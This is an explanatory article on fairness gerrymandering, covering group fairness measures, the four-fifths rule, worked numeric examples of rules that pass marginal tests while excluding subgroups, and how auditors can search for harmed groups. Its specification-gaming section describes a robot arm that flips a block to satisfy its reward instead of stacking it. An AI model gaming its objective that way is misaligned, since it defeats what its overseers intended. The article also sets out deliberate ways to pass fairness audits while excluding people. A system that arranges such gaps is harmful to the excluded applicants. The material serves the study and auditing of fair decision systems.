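# Fairness gerrymandering and the gaming of group-based objectives

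## Group fairness, chosen groups and specification gaming

Fairness gerrymandering is a failure of fairness tests that compare groups, in which a decision system treats every group on a list equally, by some agreed measure, but treats a subgroup that is not on the list very badly. The usual illustration is a hiring or lending system that accepts men and women at the same rate, and Black and white applicants at the same rate, but rejects nearly every Black woman. The name comes from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), which was written in 2017. The problem is older and does not need a computer, because any rule that sets a separate target for each of several groups can miss the people who belong to two of them.

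### Three measures of fairness

Most of the research concerns binary classifiers. These are rules, often learned from past data, that put each case into one of two classes, such as accept or reject, or high risk or low risk. By convention, one class is called "positive", even if being in it is undesirable. Many classifiers first compute a score that estimates a probability, then label the case positive if the score is high enough.

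Suppose a clinic uses a classifier to predict which patients will miss their appointments. The classifier gives each patient a score of either 0.6 or 0.2, and the clinic flags everyone with a 0.6 and double-books their slots. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged (0.6), missed | Flagged (0.6), attended | Not flagged (0.2), missed | Not flagged (0.2), attended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
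| Group B | 15 | 10 | 15 | 60 | 100 |

Statistical parity means equal rates of positive decisions across groups. The clinic flags 50% of group A and 25% of group B, so it does not satisfy statistical parity.

The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the system labels positive. Here the negative cases are the patients who turned up, and the false positives are those among them whose slots were double-booked. The rate is 20 out of 60 in group A (33%) and 10 out of 70 in group B (14%), so a patient who turns up is more than twice as likely to get a shared slot in group A as in group B.

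A score is calibrated if, among cases given the score v, a share v turn out positive. Of the patients with a score of 0.6, 30 out of 50 in group A and 15 out of 25 in group B missed their appointments, which is 60% in each group. Of those with a score of 0.2, 20% in each group missed theirs. The score is therefore perfectly calibrated in both groups, although the system fails the other two tests.

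Patients in group A miss 40% of appointments and patients in group B miss 30%. When base rates differ like this, a calibrated score cannot also equalize both false positive and false negative rates, except in trivial cases. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) traces the field's best-known dispute to this result. The dispute was over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica looked at defendants who did not reoffend, and found that the tool had labeled the Black defendants among them higher-risk almost twice as often as the white ones. The tool's developer answered that a given score predicted reoffending equally well in both groups. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) observes that both claims can be true. Buyl and De Bie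 also caution that if the data record arrests rather than crimes, and the police watch one group more closely, nobody can compute an unbiased false positive rate.

All of these measures compare a chosen statistic across chosen groups. The COMPAS dispute was about which statistic to use, while fairness gerrymandering is about which groups to compare.

### Why the list of groups is short

Members of a marginal group share one attribute, such as women or Black applicants. Members of an intersectional group share two or more, such as Black women or, in an example from *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026), white women older than 60. As *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) points out, equal acceptance rates in every intersectional group guarantee equal rates in the marginal groups, because a marginal group's rate is an average of the rates in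 the intersectional groups within it. Equal marginal rates do not guarantee equal intersectional rates, since high and low rates within a marginal group can average out.

That seems like a good reason to simply check the intersections, but regulators and developers mostly check marginal groups, for defensible reasons.

One reason is that US employment law names race, color, religion, sex and national origin as grounds of discrimination, and the official test for hiring procedures grew up around that list. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies issued guidelines on employee selection, which they explained the next year in the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979). Under their four-fifths rule of thumb, a selection rate below 80% of the most selected group's rate is a sign of adverse impact.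 Question 17 was whether an employer should compare men with women and Black with white applicants, or should compare white men, white women, Black men and Black women. The agencies chose to compare applicants separately by sex and by race, and wrote that "there is no obligation to make comparisons for subgroups". They reasoned that a neutral and objective procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex is "unlikely to have an impact against a subgroup".

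That is a prediction about how hiring procedures behave, not a mathematical certainty, though it is perhaps a reasonable one for a typing test that nobody has tuned to the rule. The agencies seem to have known it could fail, since they still required employers to keep records and treated the apparent exclusion of a subgroup as a possible sign of discrimination.

The guidelines may soon be repealed. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the federal personnel office removed references to them from its own hiring regulations, effective July 31, 2026, after a Justice Department opinion that their framework conflicts with the civil rights statute. The EEOC included their repeal in its plans for the coming year, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact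 Guidance* reports that the agency has sent a proposal to the White House for review.

European law is less specific. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases, starting in December 2027 for many of those systems. But Grazioso and colleagues note that neither the Act nor the EU's data protection regulation specifies how to measure bias. That leaves providers and standards bodies to choose the metric.

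Sample size is another reason, and the strongest. In one example from the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%). The ratio of the two rates is 75%, which fails the four-fifths rule. But the agencies would not infer adverse impact from these numbers alone, because hiring one more Black applicant in place of a white one would have made the Black rate the higher of the two. If the 20 Black applicants were split evenly into men and women, each hire would change a subgroup's rate by ten percentage points. The agencies also called for yearly checks only on groups that make up at least 2% of the labor force in the area or of the applicable workforce.

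Adding more attributes quickly reduces the number of people in each cell. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) considers a survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation, which give 2,520 cells. A dataset of 100,000 people would average about 40 per cell, but many cells would be empty because real populations are spread unevenly across them.

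Short lists of groups are also convenient. The agencies defended the four-fifths rule as a "practical and easy-to-administer" measure, and a personnel manager can produce a report with a few ratios that an investigator can read. Longer lists also need more personal data, and Buyl and De Bie cite evidence that people often hesitate to disclose facts such as their sexual orientation because they do not trust that disclosure will benefit them.

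No one could test every possible subgroup. Kearns and colleagues point out that any classifier that makes mistakes is "unfair" to the people it misclassified, if they can be defined as a group afterwards. The list of groups therefore has to be limited, and whoever writes it is choosing a partition, a division of the population into cells that do not overlap. Checking race and then sex uses two coarse partitions, but never the finer one with a cell for each combination of race and sex.

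### The example that gave the problem its name

Kearns and colleagues open with a toy example (Example 1.1) in which half of a population is Black and half white, and half is male and half female. The two attributes are independent, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the population. A classifier accepts all the Black men and white women and nobody else. It therefore accepts 50% of men, women, Black people and white people, which satisfies statistical parity exactly for every marginal group. Yet it rejects all Black women and all white men.

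Switching to error rates does not help. If the true labels are also a coin flip, independent of race and sex, the false positive rate is 50% in all four marginal groups but 100% for Black men and 0% for Black women.

The name comes from electoral gerrymandering, in which politicians draw district boundaries to secure a result in advance. The comparison is good but slightly inexact. A politician who gerrymanders moves the boundaries and takes the voters as given, whereas in Example 1.1 the groups, defined by race or by sex, are fixed and the decisions follow a pattern that comparing those groups can't reveal. Someone could also do something closer to electoral gerrymandering by choosing which groups to report after seeing the results.

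The word "gerrymandering" also suggests intent, but the problem can arise by accident. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a classifier that "can be engineered to appear fair", while Kearns and colleagues refer in their abstract to "(intentional or inadvertent)" gerrymandering. They also report that standard machine learning methods produced similar violations on real datasets, although no one was trying to cause them. The term therefore describes a pattern of results, whether or not anyone intended it.

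### Specification gaming and Goodhart's law

Researchers who train artificial agents use the related term "specification gaming". Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use it for behavior that meets an objective exactly as written but fails to produce the "intended outcome". In one of their cases, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

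Two of their points matter for fairness tests. They blame the specification rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, which did what its reward called for. They also expect the problem to grow as algorithms improve, because a strong optimizer can find an odd solution that a weaker one would miss.

The definition depends on the word "intended", which is easier to apply to the Lego example than to a hiring rule. The agencies behind the four-fifths rule considered subgroups but decided not to require the comparison, because they expected no harm there. They presumably still intended to protect Black women, since they meant to end discrimination by race and by sex. But that reading needs an argument, and whether a given case counts as gaming depends partly on that argument.

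Goodhart's law is the more general idea. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, which *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits to Strathern (1997), is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes the target. The same paper retells a story from colonial Hanoi, where the government paid a bounty on rat tails and rat catchers cut off the tails but released the rats so they would breed.

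David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split the law into four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarize:

- Regressional: the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, so selecting on the measure gets less of the goal than hoped. Someone who picks basketball players by height alone will run into this.
- Extremal: the correlation holds in the ordinary range and breaks down at the extremes to which optimization pushes.
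- Causal: the measure moves with the goal without causing it, so pushing on the measure does nothing for the goal.
- Adversarial: somebody games the measure on purpose.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats specification gaming as an instance of Goodhart's law. That seems right, but Goodhart's law requires pressure to score well on the measure, and the definition of fairness gerrymandering does not. A fairness test can miss a badly treated subgroup before anyone has had a reason to optimize for the test.

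### Three ways a gap can arise

The acceptance rates in Example 1.1 could arise in three distinct ways, and arguments about fairness gerrymandering go wrong when people treat them as the same.

An *incidental* gap is one that nobody optimized for. For example, a company might train a résumé screener on its past hiring decisions. Its managers used to hire Black men for the warehouse and white women for the office, and rarely hired Black women for any job. The screener learns this pattern. Later the company compares acceptance rates by race and by sex and finds them equal. The test was too coarse to detect the gap for Black women, but nobody had optimized the screener to pass it, so there was no Goodhart effect.

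An *optimized* gap appears when the test becomes part of the training objective. Suppose a developer asks for the most accurate classifier that accepts men and women at equal rates, and Black and white applicants at equal rates. Suppose also that an unconstrained model would accept too few women and too few Black people to comply. The training algorithm has to raise both rates, and it will do so wherever that reduces accuracy on the training data the least. If that means accepting more white women and Black men, the acceptance rate for Black women can stay the same or even fall, because no term in the objective refers to Black women specifically. This can happen without anyone wanting it. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) draws a similar general lesson from research on Goodhart's law, which is that the gap between measure and goal widens with optimization pressure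 and is a property of the measure rather than of anyone's intent.

A gap is *arranged* when someone deliberately creates it to pass the test while treating some people worse. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) described this years before the term fairness gerrymandering existed. It points out that statistical parity for a group does not imply parity for its subsets, and that this "can be maliciously exploited in many ways". In one hypothetical example, a firm keeps its rates equal by deliberately selecting unqualified members of a minority, then uses their poor results to justify discrimination. The paper also mentions a milder variant that apparently does occur, in which firms that know auditors will count their interviews invite enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest ones. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) calls such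 maneuvers "masking" and rates statistical parity as the easiest measure to game. Statistical parity ignores who was qualified, so a firm can meet the required rate by selecting any members of the group.

Incidental, optimized and arranged gaps can look the same in a table of acceptance rates. A developer who suspects an optimized gap can retrain the model without the fairness constraints and see whether the subgroup does better. If it does, the constraints were at least part of the cause. The real-data violations that Kearns and colleagues report show that gaps can arise without anyone intending them, but those violations alone do not show whether a gap is incidental or optimized. Evidence that someone arranged a gap has to come from outside the model, from emails, design documents or testimony about intent.

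## Why constraints on listed groups leave room for harm

Requiring equal acceptance rates across races and across sexes constrains only a few averages. The rates for each combination of race and sex can still vary, and it is easy to calculate how much.

### Counting the freedom

A population with d yes-or-no attributes divides into 2^d cells, and a decision rule has an acceptance rate in each. *Intersectional Fairness* (2023) represents the cells as the corners of a cube. With three attributes (sex, race, and age over or under 40), each corner is a full combination, such as Black women over 40. Each edge joins two corners and represents a combination of two attributes, such as Black women of any age. Each face has four corners and represents a marginal group, such as women. The rate on an edge or face is a weighted average of the rates at its corners.

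A marginal fairness test looks only at the faces. Suppose an employer fixes the overall acceptance rate, which gives one linear equation in the cell rates. Requiring women to have the overall rate gives another, and men then have it automatically. Each further attribute adds one equation, for d + 1 in total. That leaves 2^d − d − 1 independent ways to change the cell rates without changing any rate on the list. (The count assumes that every cell contains someone. Rates also have to stay between 0% and 100%, which limits how far each change can go.)

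| Attributes | Cells | Free directions after testing single attributes | Free directions after testing all pairs too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 26 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,013 | 968 |

With two attributes, the single free direction is a swap. Start with a rule that accepts half of every cell. Take some acceptances from Black women and give them to Black men, so that the total for Black applicants stays the same. Then take equally many from white men and give them to white women, which restores the totals for men and for women. Here is the swap with invented numbers:

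| | Applicants | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 40 | 20 (50%) | 0 (0%) |
| Black men | 60 | 30 (50%) | 50 (83%) |
| White women | 400 | 200 (50%) | 220 (55%) |
| White men | 500 | 250 (50%) | 230 (46%) |

The rule still accepts exactly 50% of women, men, Black applicants and white applicants. Small subgroups are the most exposed because excluding them requires few changes elsewhere. Excluding all 40 Black women takes only 20 swapped acceptances among Black applicants and 20 among white applicants, which barely changes the acceptance rates of white women and white men.

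### A rule that passes every test but the last

The obvious response is to test pairs of attributes as well. The table suggests that this will not be enough, and a classic function from computer science, the parity function, shows how badly it can fail. (Parity here means odd or even, and has nothing to do with statistical parity.)

Suppose k yes-or-no attributes are independent, each is held by half the population, and a rule accepts anyone who has an odd number of them. Any group defined by fewer than k of the attributes leaves at least one unspecified, and half of the group has that attribute. Adding or removing it changes a person's count by one and reverses the decision, so the rule accepts exactly 50% of the group. In a group defined by all k attributes, everyone has the same count, so the acceptance rate is either 0% or 100%.

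Kearns and colleagues open their paper with the k = 2 case of this rule. If k = 3 and the attributes are being a woman, being Black and being over 40, the rule accepts white women under 40, Black men under 40, white men over 40 and Black women over 40. An auditor who compares the four combinations of any two of these attributes finds a 50% acceptance rate in each, even though the rule rejects every Black woman under 40.

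The same thing can happen with any number of attributes. If an auditor tests all combinations of up to five attributes, a parity rule on six will pass. Such a rule is contrived, and nobody would write one by hand for hiring, but it shows that good results on all the smaller combinations guarantee nothing about the larger ones without further assumptions.

### A constraint that produces the gap

A free direction is harmless if nothing pushes the rule along it. Optimizing for accuracy can push it that way, as in the following example, which can be solved by hand. The numbers are again invented.

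Four groups of equal size apply for something. The qualified share is 60% among Black men, 20% among Black women, 70% among white men and 60% among white women. The system's only inputs are race and sex, so it can only set an acceptance rate for each of the four groups. A decision is correct if it accepts a qualified person or rejects an unqualified one.

Rejecting everyone gives an accuracy of 47.5%, the share of applicants who are unqualified. Accepting everyone in a cell with qualified share q changes the accuracy by (2q − 1)/4, which is +5 percentage points for Black men, −15 for Black women, +10 for white men and +5 for white women. With no fairness constraint, the most accurate rule accepts the three cells that raise accuracy and rejects Black women, which gives an accuracy of 67.5%.

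A marginal test would catch that rule at once, since it accepts all men but only half of women, and all white applicants but only half of Black applicants. So the developer adds the two constraints. Write BM, BW, WM and WW for the four acceptance rates:

- Parity by race: BM + BW = WM + WW
- Parity by sex: BM + WM = BW + WW

Adding the two equations gives BM = WW, and subtracting one from the other gives BW = WM. The constraints therefore require equal acceptance rates within each diagonal pair of cells. Accepting Black men and white women gains 10 points, but accepting Black women and white men loses 5, because it loses 15 on Black women and gains only 10 on white men. The best rule therefore accepts all Black men and white women and rejects everyone else, as in Example 1.1.

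If the developer requires equal rates in all four cells, it can only choose a single rate for everybody. The best option is to accept everyone, at 52.5%.

| Constraint | Black men | Black women | White men | White women | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Parity by race and by sex | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 57.5% |
| Parity across all four cells | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52.5% |

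The constraint produces the gerrymandered rule. Black women had a rate of 0% both before and after the constraint, but it removed the disparity that would have alerted an auditor. White men, who have the highest qualified share, went from 100% to 0% because the equations tie their rate to that of Black women. If the developer retrained the system without the constraint to check its effect, the rate for white men would rise, while the rate for Black women would stay at 0%.

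When the cells are equal in size, marginal parity leads to this pattern only if the average share of qualified people is above 50% in one diagonal pair and below 50% in the other. Here the averages are 60% and 45%. If more than 30% of Black women were qualified, both averages would exceed 50%, and the best rule under marginal parity would accept everyone.

The system's limited information about each applicant also matters. If it could identify exactly who is qualified, its errors in a cell would come only from the difference between the acceptance rate and the qualified share. The best possible accuracy under parity by race and by sex would then be 87.5%. A rule that accepts 60% of every cell reaches it, and so does a rule that accepts 60% of Black men and white women but only 20% of Black women and white men. With better information, the gap no longer improves accuracy in this example, but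 the objective still does not favor the even rule over the uneven one.

With three attributes, the reward can return. Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020), in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, give an example with independent attributes, each held by half the population. A cell's qualified share starts at 50% and is multiplied by 1.2 for each attribute its members have and by 0.8 for each one they lack. They measure error as the average difference between a cell's acceptance rate and its qualified share, as in the perfect-information case above.

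| Attributes a person has | Cells | Qualified share | Best rate, parity on each attribute | Best rate, parity across all cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 86.4% | 46.4% | 38.4% |
| Two | 3 | 57.6% | 57.6% | 38.4% |
| One | 3 | 38.4% | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| None | 1 | 25.6% | 65.6% | 38.4% |
| Average error | | | 10.0% | 14.8% |

Under marginal parity, the most qualified cell gets a lower rate than the least qualified one, because adjusting the cells at the two extremes closes the gaps most efficiently. Lowering the rate of people with all three attributes narrows the gap on every attribute, whereas lowering the rate of people with two attributes narrows two gaps and widens the third. The optimizer therefore leaves the mixed cells at their accurate rates and makes the whole correction at the extremes.

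The outcome is a softened version of the parity function. Cells with an even number of attributes have rates above 50%, and cells with an odd number have rates below it. The cell rates range from 38.4% to 65.6%, a ratio of 59%, which would fail the four-fifths rule. Testing pairs of attributes would hardly reveal this disparity, because each pair's combinations have rates of 48% or 52%. The pattern results from minimizing error under three ordinary constraints, without anyone designing it.

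### What parity in every cell guarantees

Parity in every cell does guarantee parity in the marginal groups. Yang and colleagues prove this for every group that the same attributes can define, however the groups overlap. Their proof covers any measure of violation that is quasi-convex, meaning that its value at an average never exceeds the largest of the values averaged. Differences in acceptance rates and in error rates both qualify. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) proves a similar theorem for a measure that, like the four-fifths rule, uses ratios of rates.

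This guarantee holds only if the measure treats all cells alike. It fails for the measure Kearns and colleagues use, which multiplies each group's violation by its share of the population so that tiny groups do not dominate. For example, two cells that each hold 10% of the population and fall 10 percentage points short of the overall rate have a weighted violation of 0.01 each, while the group that combines them has 0.02. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* points out that a developer who uses the weighted measure must therefore list every group at every level. For d yes-or-no attributes, Yang and colleagues count 2d marginal groups, 2^d cells and 3^d groups at all levels together. With ten attributes, those counts are 20, 1,024 and 59,049.

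All the cells must also have the same rate as one another. If acceptance rates differ between departments, a university can accept men and women at identical rates within each department and still have a large gap overall. Buyl and De Bie recount that in 1973 the University of California, Berkeley accepted 44% of men and 35% of women who applied for graduate study, although women did better than men in most of the departments they show. More women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

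The larger limitation is that the theorem covers only groups that the chosen attributes can define. Equal rates across all four combinations of race and sex do not guarantee an equal rate for Black women under 40, as the parity rule on three attributes shows. Splitting the groups by one more attribute protects more people, but rates can still differ in the same way within the new groups.

### Choosing people within a group

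So far a rule has consisted of one rate per cell. A real system also chooses which members of the cell to accept, and that choice has no effect on a parity test. Most of the warnings in Dwork and colleagues are about this. In one of their three examples of unfairness under exact statistical parity, a firm deliberately selects unqualified members of a minority, but the other two can happen without such malice.

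One such harm is "reduced utility". Suppose that in a minority culture the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the rest of the population the reverse is true. An organization that wants talented people but does not know about this difference recruits from finance, at equal rates from both groups. It gets the most talented candidates from the majority and the less talented ones from the minority. The mistake comes from ignoring group membership, so a policy of ignoring it would not make the mistake less likely.

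In "subset targeting", an advertiser shows an ad to equal shares of a protected group and of everyone else, but picks people inside the group who are likely to want the product and people outside it who are very unlikely to. The audience satisfies parity, but nearly everyone who clicks belongs to the group, so the advertiser can infer a person's membership from a click.

Dwork and colleagues also frame the point in terms of privacy, writing that the protection parity gives is "not hereditary". In one of their cases, an advertiser wants to avoid people who have AIDS, while a parity rule protects people with HIV. If one in ten people with HIV has AIDS, the advertiser can create a category containing everyone with AIDS and a random tenth of the people without HIV. Parity holds because the category contains 10% of each group. The advertiser then refuses to serve anyone in it, which excludes every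 person with AIDS and a tenth of the people without HIV.

A related trick in their catalog is "reverse tokenism", in which a bank rejects one obviously strong applicant from outside the protected group so that it can cite the case if accused of discrimination. Rejecting the white men in the four-cell example serves a similar purpose, because it balances the figures.

Fairness gerrymandering and subset targeting overlap heavily, though *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, 2019) treats them as the same thing. Subset targeting is somewhat broader because the subset can depend on talent, illness or taste, which no list of protected attributes would include. Testing more intersections of race, sex and age does not cover subsets defined by these traits.

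Dwork and colleagues propose dropping the comparison of groups and requiring that a system treat similar individuals similarly. This would rule out passing over a strong minority candidate for a weak one. But it requires a measure of how similar two people are for the task, and Buyl and De Bie object that anyone with an unbiased measure could use it to build an unbiased classifier directly. The objection seems right for hiring, where people usually disagree about who is qualified, but it is weaker where an accepted measure already exists.

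### When marginal tests are enough

Marginal tests are enough to rule out disparities between subgroups if each attribute adds or subtracts a fixed number of percentage points from a person's acceptance rate, whatever the person's other attributes. Parity on every attribute means that the acceptance rate is uncorrelated with each attribute, and hence with any weighted sum of them. The acceptance rate is itself such a sum, so it is uncorrelated with itself, which is possible only if it is the same in every cell. The 2^d − d − 1 free directions are therefore all interactions, in which the effect of one attribute depends on another. When federal agencies predicted in 1979 that a neutral hiring test was unlikely to harm a subgroup, they were in effect assuming that interactions are small.

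Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, analyze the case in which the effects multiply instead. They measure unfairness as the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' rates, for the worst pair of groups. If the attributes are independent both in the population and among people who receive the same decision, the worst gap between any two cells is no larger than the sum of the marginal gaps. So if the marginal gaps are zero, all cells have equal rates.

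Small gaps between listed groups can compound where the groups intersect. Take four equal cells with acceptance rates of 50% for white men, 40% for white women, 40% for Black men and 32% for Black women. Women's rate is 80% of men's, and the Black rate is 80% of the white rate, so the rule just passes the four-fifths test for both sex and race. But Black women's rate is only 64% of white men's. With a third attribute that had the same 80% ratio, the rate for the subgroup disadvantaged on all three would be about 51% of the rate for the most advantaged subgroup. A subgroup can therefore fall well below a threshold that every listed group meets, even when the effects of the attributes simply multiply and nobody tries to game the test.

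The hardest condition to meet is that the protected attributes be independent among people who receive the same decision. In Example 1.1, race and sex are independent among applicants, but everyone accepted is either a Black man or a white woman, so race determines sex among them. Molina and Loiseau give a milder counterexample, in which two attributes are independent and every marginal rate is 50%, but each combination of attributes has a rate of either 75% or 25%. They acknowledge that their conditions are "almost never randomly satisfied".

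They therefore prove a weaker bound for the general case, which applies to all but a fraction δ of randomly drawn comparisons between people. It adds a penalty of 2√2 · s*/√δ to the marginal gaps, where s* measures the distance from independence. At δ = 0.1, the value in their experiments, the penalty is about nine times s*, so an s* of only 0.1 would allow the ratio between two groups to be a further 2.4 times worse. A small and very badly treated subgroup could also fall entirely within the excluded tenth of comparisons. The bound is practical because an auditor can estimate s* from the dataset as a whole, without having many people in each cell. Molina and Loiseau also use it to decide which attributes to test jointly, by merging the ones that depend on each other most.

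### Possible and common

Constructions like these prove what a fairness constraint permits, but they cannot show how often real systems produce the patterns it permits. The count of free directions includes every pattern the equations allow, and learning algorithms do not choose among those patterns at random.

In Molina and Loiseau's experiments, how much the marginal gaps revealed about the cells depended on the data. For their synthetic data, they drew the cell rates for ten attributes at random. Each marginal rate was an average over 512 cells and came out close to 50%, so the marginal gaps were near zero and revealed almost nothing about the cells. They also trained a classifier to predict poverty from about 2.5 million US census records from 1990, and tested it on sets of eight attributes. On average, the sum of the marginal gaps was reasonably close to the true worst gap between cells.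 The census result is more realistic, but it probably overstates how well marginal tests work. To compute the true gap, they kept only sets of attributes in which every cell had people with both decisions, which left out the sparse combinations where an unnoticed gap is most likely.

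## How hard it is to find the harmed subgroup

An auditor who worries about unlisted subgroups has to search for them, and the number of candidates grows very quickly with the number of attributes. Kearns and colleagues defined what the auditor should look for and worked out what the search requires. It usually needs a manageable amount of data but may need too much computing.

### Weighting a gap by the size of the group

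Their definition starts from a group class, the set of subgroups on which the fairness condition must hold. It might contain every group that some combination of race, sex, age and disability can define. For each group, the auditor multiplies the group's share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. The classifier meets the condition if this product is at most a chosen number γ (gamma) for every group in the class:

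share of population × |group's rate − overall rate| ≤ γ

With γ at 0.01, the condition allows the following rates.

| Group's share of the population | Largest gap allowed | Rates allowed if 50% are accepted overall | Rates allowed if 20% are accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points | 48% to 52% | 18% to 22% |
| 10% | 10 points | 40% to 60% | 10% to 30% |
| 5% | 20 points | 30% to 70% | 0% to 40% |
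| 2% | 50 points | 0% to 100% | 0% to 70% |

Under the condition, a group that makes up 2% of the population is allowed to differ from the overall rate by 50 percentage points. If the overall rate is 50%, the group's rate can be anything from 0% to 100%, so the condition does not protect the group. More selective systems can exclude larger groups. A system that accepts 20% of people can reject everyone in a group that makes up 5% of the population, and a system that accepts 10% can reject everyone in a group that makes up 10%.

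The product is the number of acceptances a group has gained or lost, compared with what the overall rate would give it, divided by the size of the whole population. In the earlier swap among 1,000 applicants, all 40 Black women were rejected, so they had 20 fewer acceptances than the overall rate would give them. The 500 white men also had 20 fewer. Both groups therefore have a weighted violation of 0.02, although the acceptance rate fell by 50 percentage points for Black women and only 4 for white men. An auditor who reports the weighted violation should also report the groups' acceptance rates.

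For false positive rates, the weight is the share of the population that belongs to the group and is truly negative. If a group makes up 4% of the population and half its members are truly negative, its weight is 2%.

Kearns and colleagues justify the weighting on the grounds that nobody can estimate a rate accurately from a handful of people. That is a good reason when the auditor has a small sample, but a weaker one when the auditor has the full record of past decisions. With the full record, the auditor can count exactly how many Black women an employer rejected, and only the system's treatment of future applicants remains uncertain. Instead of weighting, an auditor could set a minimum group size and compare the rates of all groups above it.

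### How much data the search needs

An audit that checks many groups at once will find a few that look badly treated purely by chance. More data reduces these false alarms, and the amount needed grows much more slowly than the number of groups.

Suppose an auditor wants to estimate the share of the population that belongs to a certain group and was accepted, to within one percentage point and with 95% confidence. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, this takes a sample of about 18,400 people. The auditor needs only four times as many, about 73,400, to reach the same precision for all 59,049 groups that ten yes-or-no attributes define.

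Attributes such as age and income can define infinitely many groups, so counting groups no longer works. Kearns and colleagues instead use the VC dimension, the largest number of people that a class of groups can divide in every possible way. If each group is "everyone older than some age", a cutoff can include or exclude any one person, but no cutoff can include the younger of two people and leave out the older. The VC dimension is therefore 1. For groups defined by a cutoff on a weighted score of d attributes, it is d + 1.

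An auditor can estimate every group's weighted violation to within ε from a sample proportional to the VC dimension of the set of groups divided by ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. If a weighted score of attributes defines the groups, doubling the number of attributes roughly doubles the sample needed, and halving ε quadruples it. This bound applies to auditing a fixed classifier. If a developer also uses the data to choose the classifier, the auditor has to add the VC dimension of the set of possible classifiers to that of the groups.

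If the class contains every possible subgroup of a large population, its VC dimension is too large for any realistic sample. Kearns and colleagues make this objection to an earlier method by Zhang and Neill, which searched all subgroups and so risked finding patterns that were only noise.

The figure of 73,400 people is also less reassuring for small groups. By the same inequality, estimating the acceptance rate to within five points in every group that makes up 2% of the population requires about 2,900 members of each. That means sampling about 147,000 people, more applicants than most employers will ever have.

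### Why auditing is a prediction problem

With enough data, the remaining task is to find the group with the largest violation. Kearns and colleagues prove that this task is equivalent to a well-known problem in machine learning. The argument is easiest to follow when the classifier accepts exactly half of the population.

Suppose the auditor tries to predict each decision from the protected attributes alone. Guessing is right half the time. In the swap example, the auditor could predict that the system rejects Black women and accepts everyone else. This is right for all 40 Black women and for the 500 people accepted among the other 960 applicants, or 540 of 1,000 decisions, which is 40 more than guessing would get. Half of that gain comes from the 20 acceptances that Black women lost. The other half comes from the people outside the group who received those acceptances, since the system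 still accepts 500 people. In general, if a harmed group has a weighted violation of v, the auditor can use membership in it to predict the decisions with an accuracy of 50% + 2v.

The argument also works in reverse. Suppose a program predicts the decisions with 54% accuracy. The group it expects the system to reject must then have 20 fewer acceptances per 1,000 people than the overall rate would give it, and everyone else must have 20 more. Both groups have a weighted violation of 0.02, in opposite directions. If the program does worse than chance, the harmed group is instead the people it expects the system to accept. So any predictor that does better or worse than chance identifies a harmed subgroup. Kearns and colleagues prove this with slightly looser numbers. The exact relation follows from an identity in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024).

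The prediction problem is called weak agnostic learning. "Agnostic" means the labels can arise in any way, and "weak" means the learner only has to do slightly better than chance. More exactly, whenever some rule in the class has error at most ½ − ε, the learner must find a rule with error at most ½ − ε′, where ε′ may be smaller than ε. Here the labels are the classifier's decisions, and the rules are the groups in the class.

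At other base rates, plain accuracy is misleading. If a system accepts 10% of people, always predicting rejection is right 90% of the time but identifies no harmed group. The auditor can fix this by giving accepted people more weight, so that acceptances and rejections have equal total weight. The same argument then applies. To audit false positive rates, the auditor runs the same search only on people whose true label is negative.

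Because of this equivalence, an auditor can search for a harmed group with ordinary machine learning tools such as logistic regression, boosting or a neural network. If one of them predicts the decisions better than chance, the auditor has a candidate group and can confirm the violation by counting acceptances in fresh data. If the tool finds nothing, a better tool might still find a harmed group.

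Example 1.1, in which the system accepts only Black men and white women, shows how easily a search can miss a harmed subgroup. Neither race nor sex alone is correlated with the decision, so a linear regression on the two attributes gives both a weight of zero and predicts a 50% chance of acceptance for everyone. But the rule "reject Black women, accept everyone else" predicts 75% of the decisions correctly. Adding a term for the combination of race and sex would reveal the pattern, but an auditor with dozens of attributes would have to know which combinations to add. Hsu and colleagues point out that early experiments on subgroup fairness, including those of Kearns and colleagues, searched for the worst group using linear regression, which was not guaranteed to find it.

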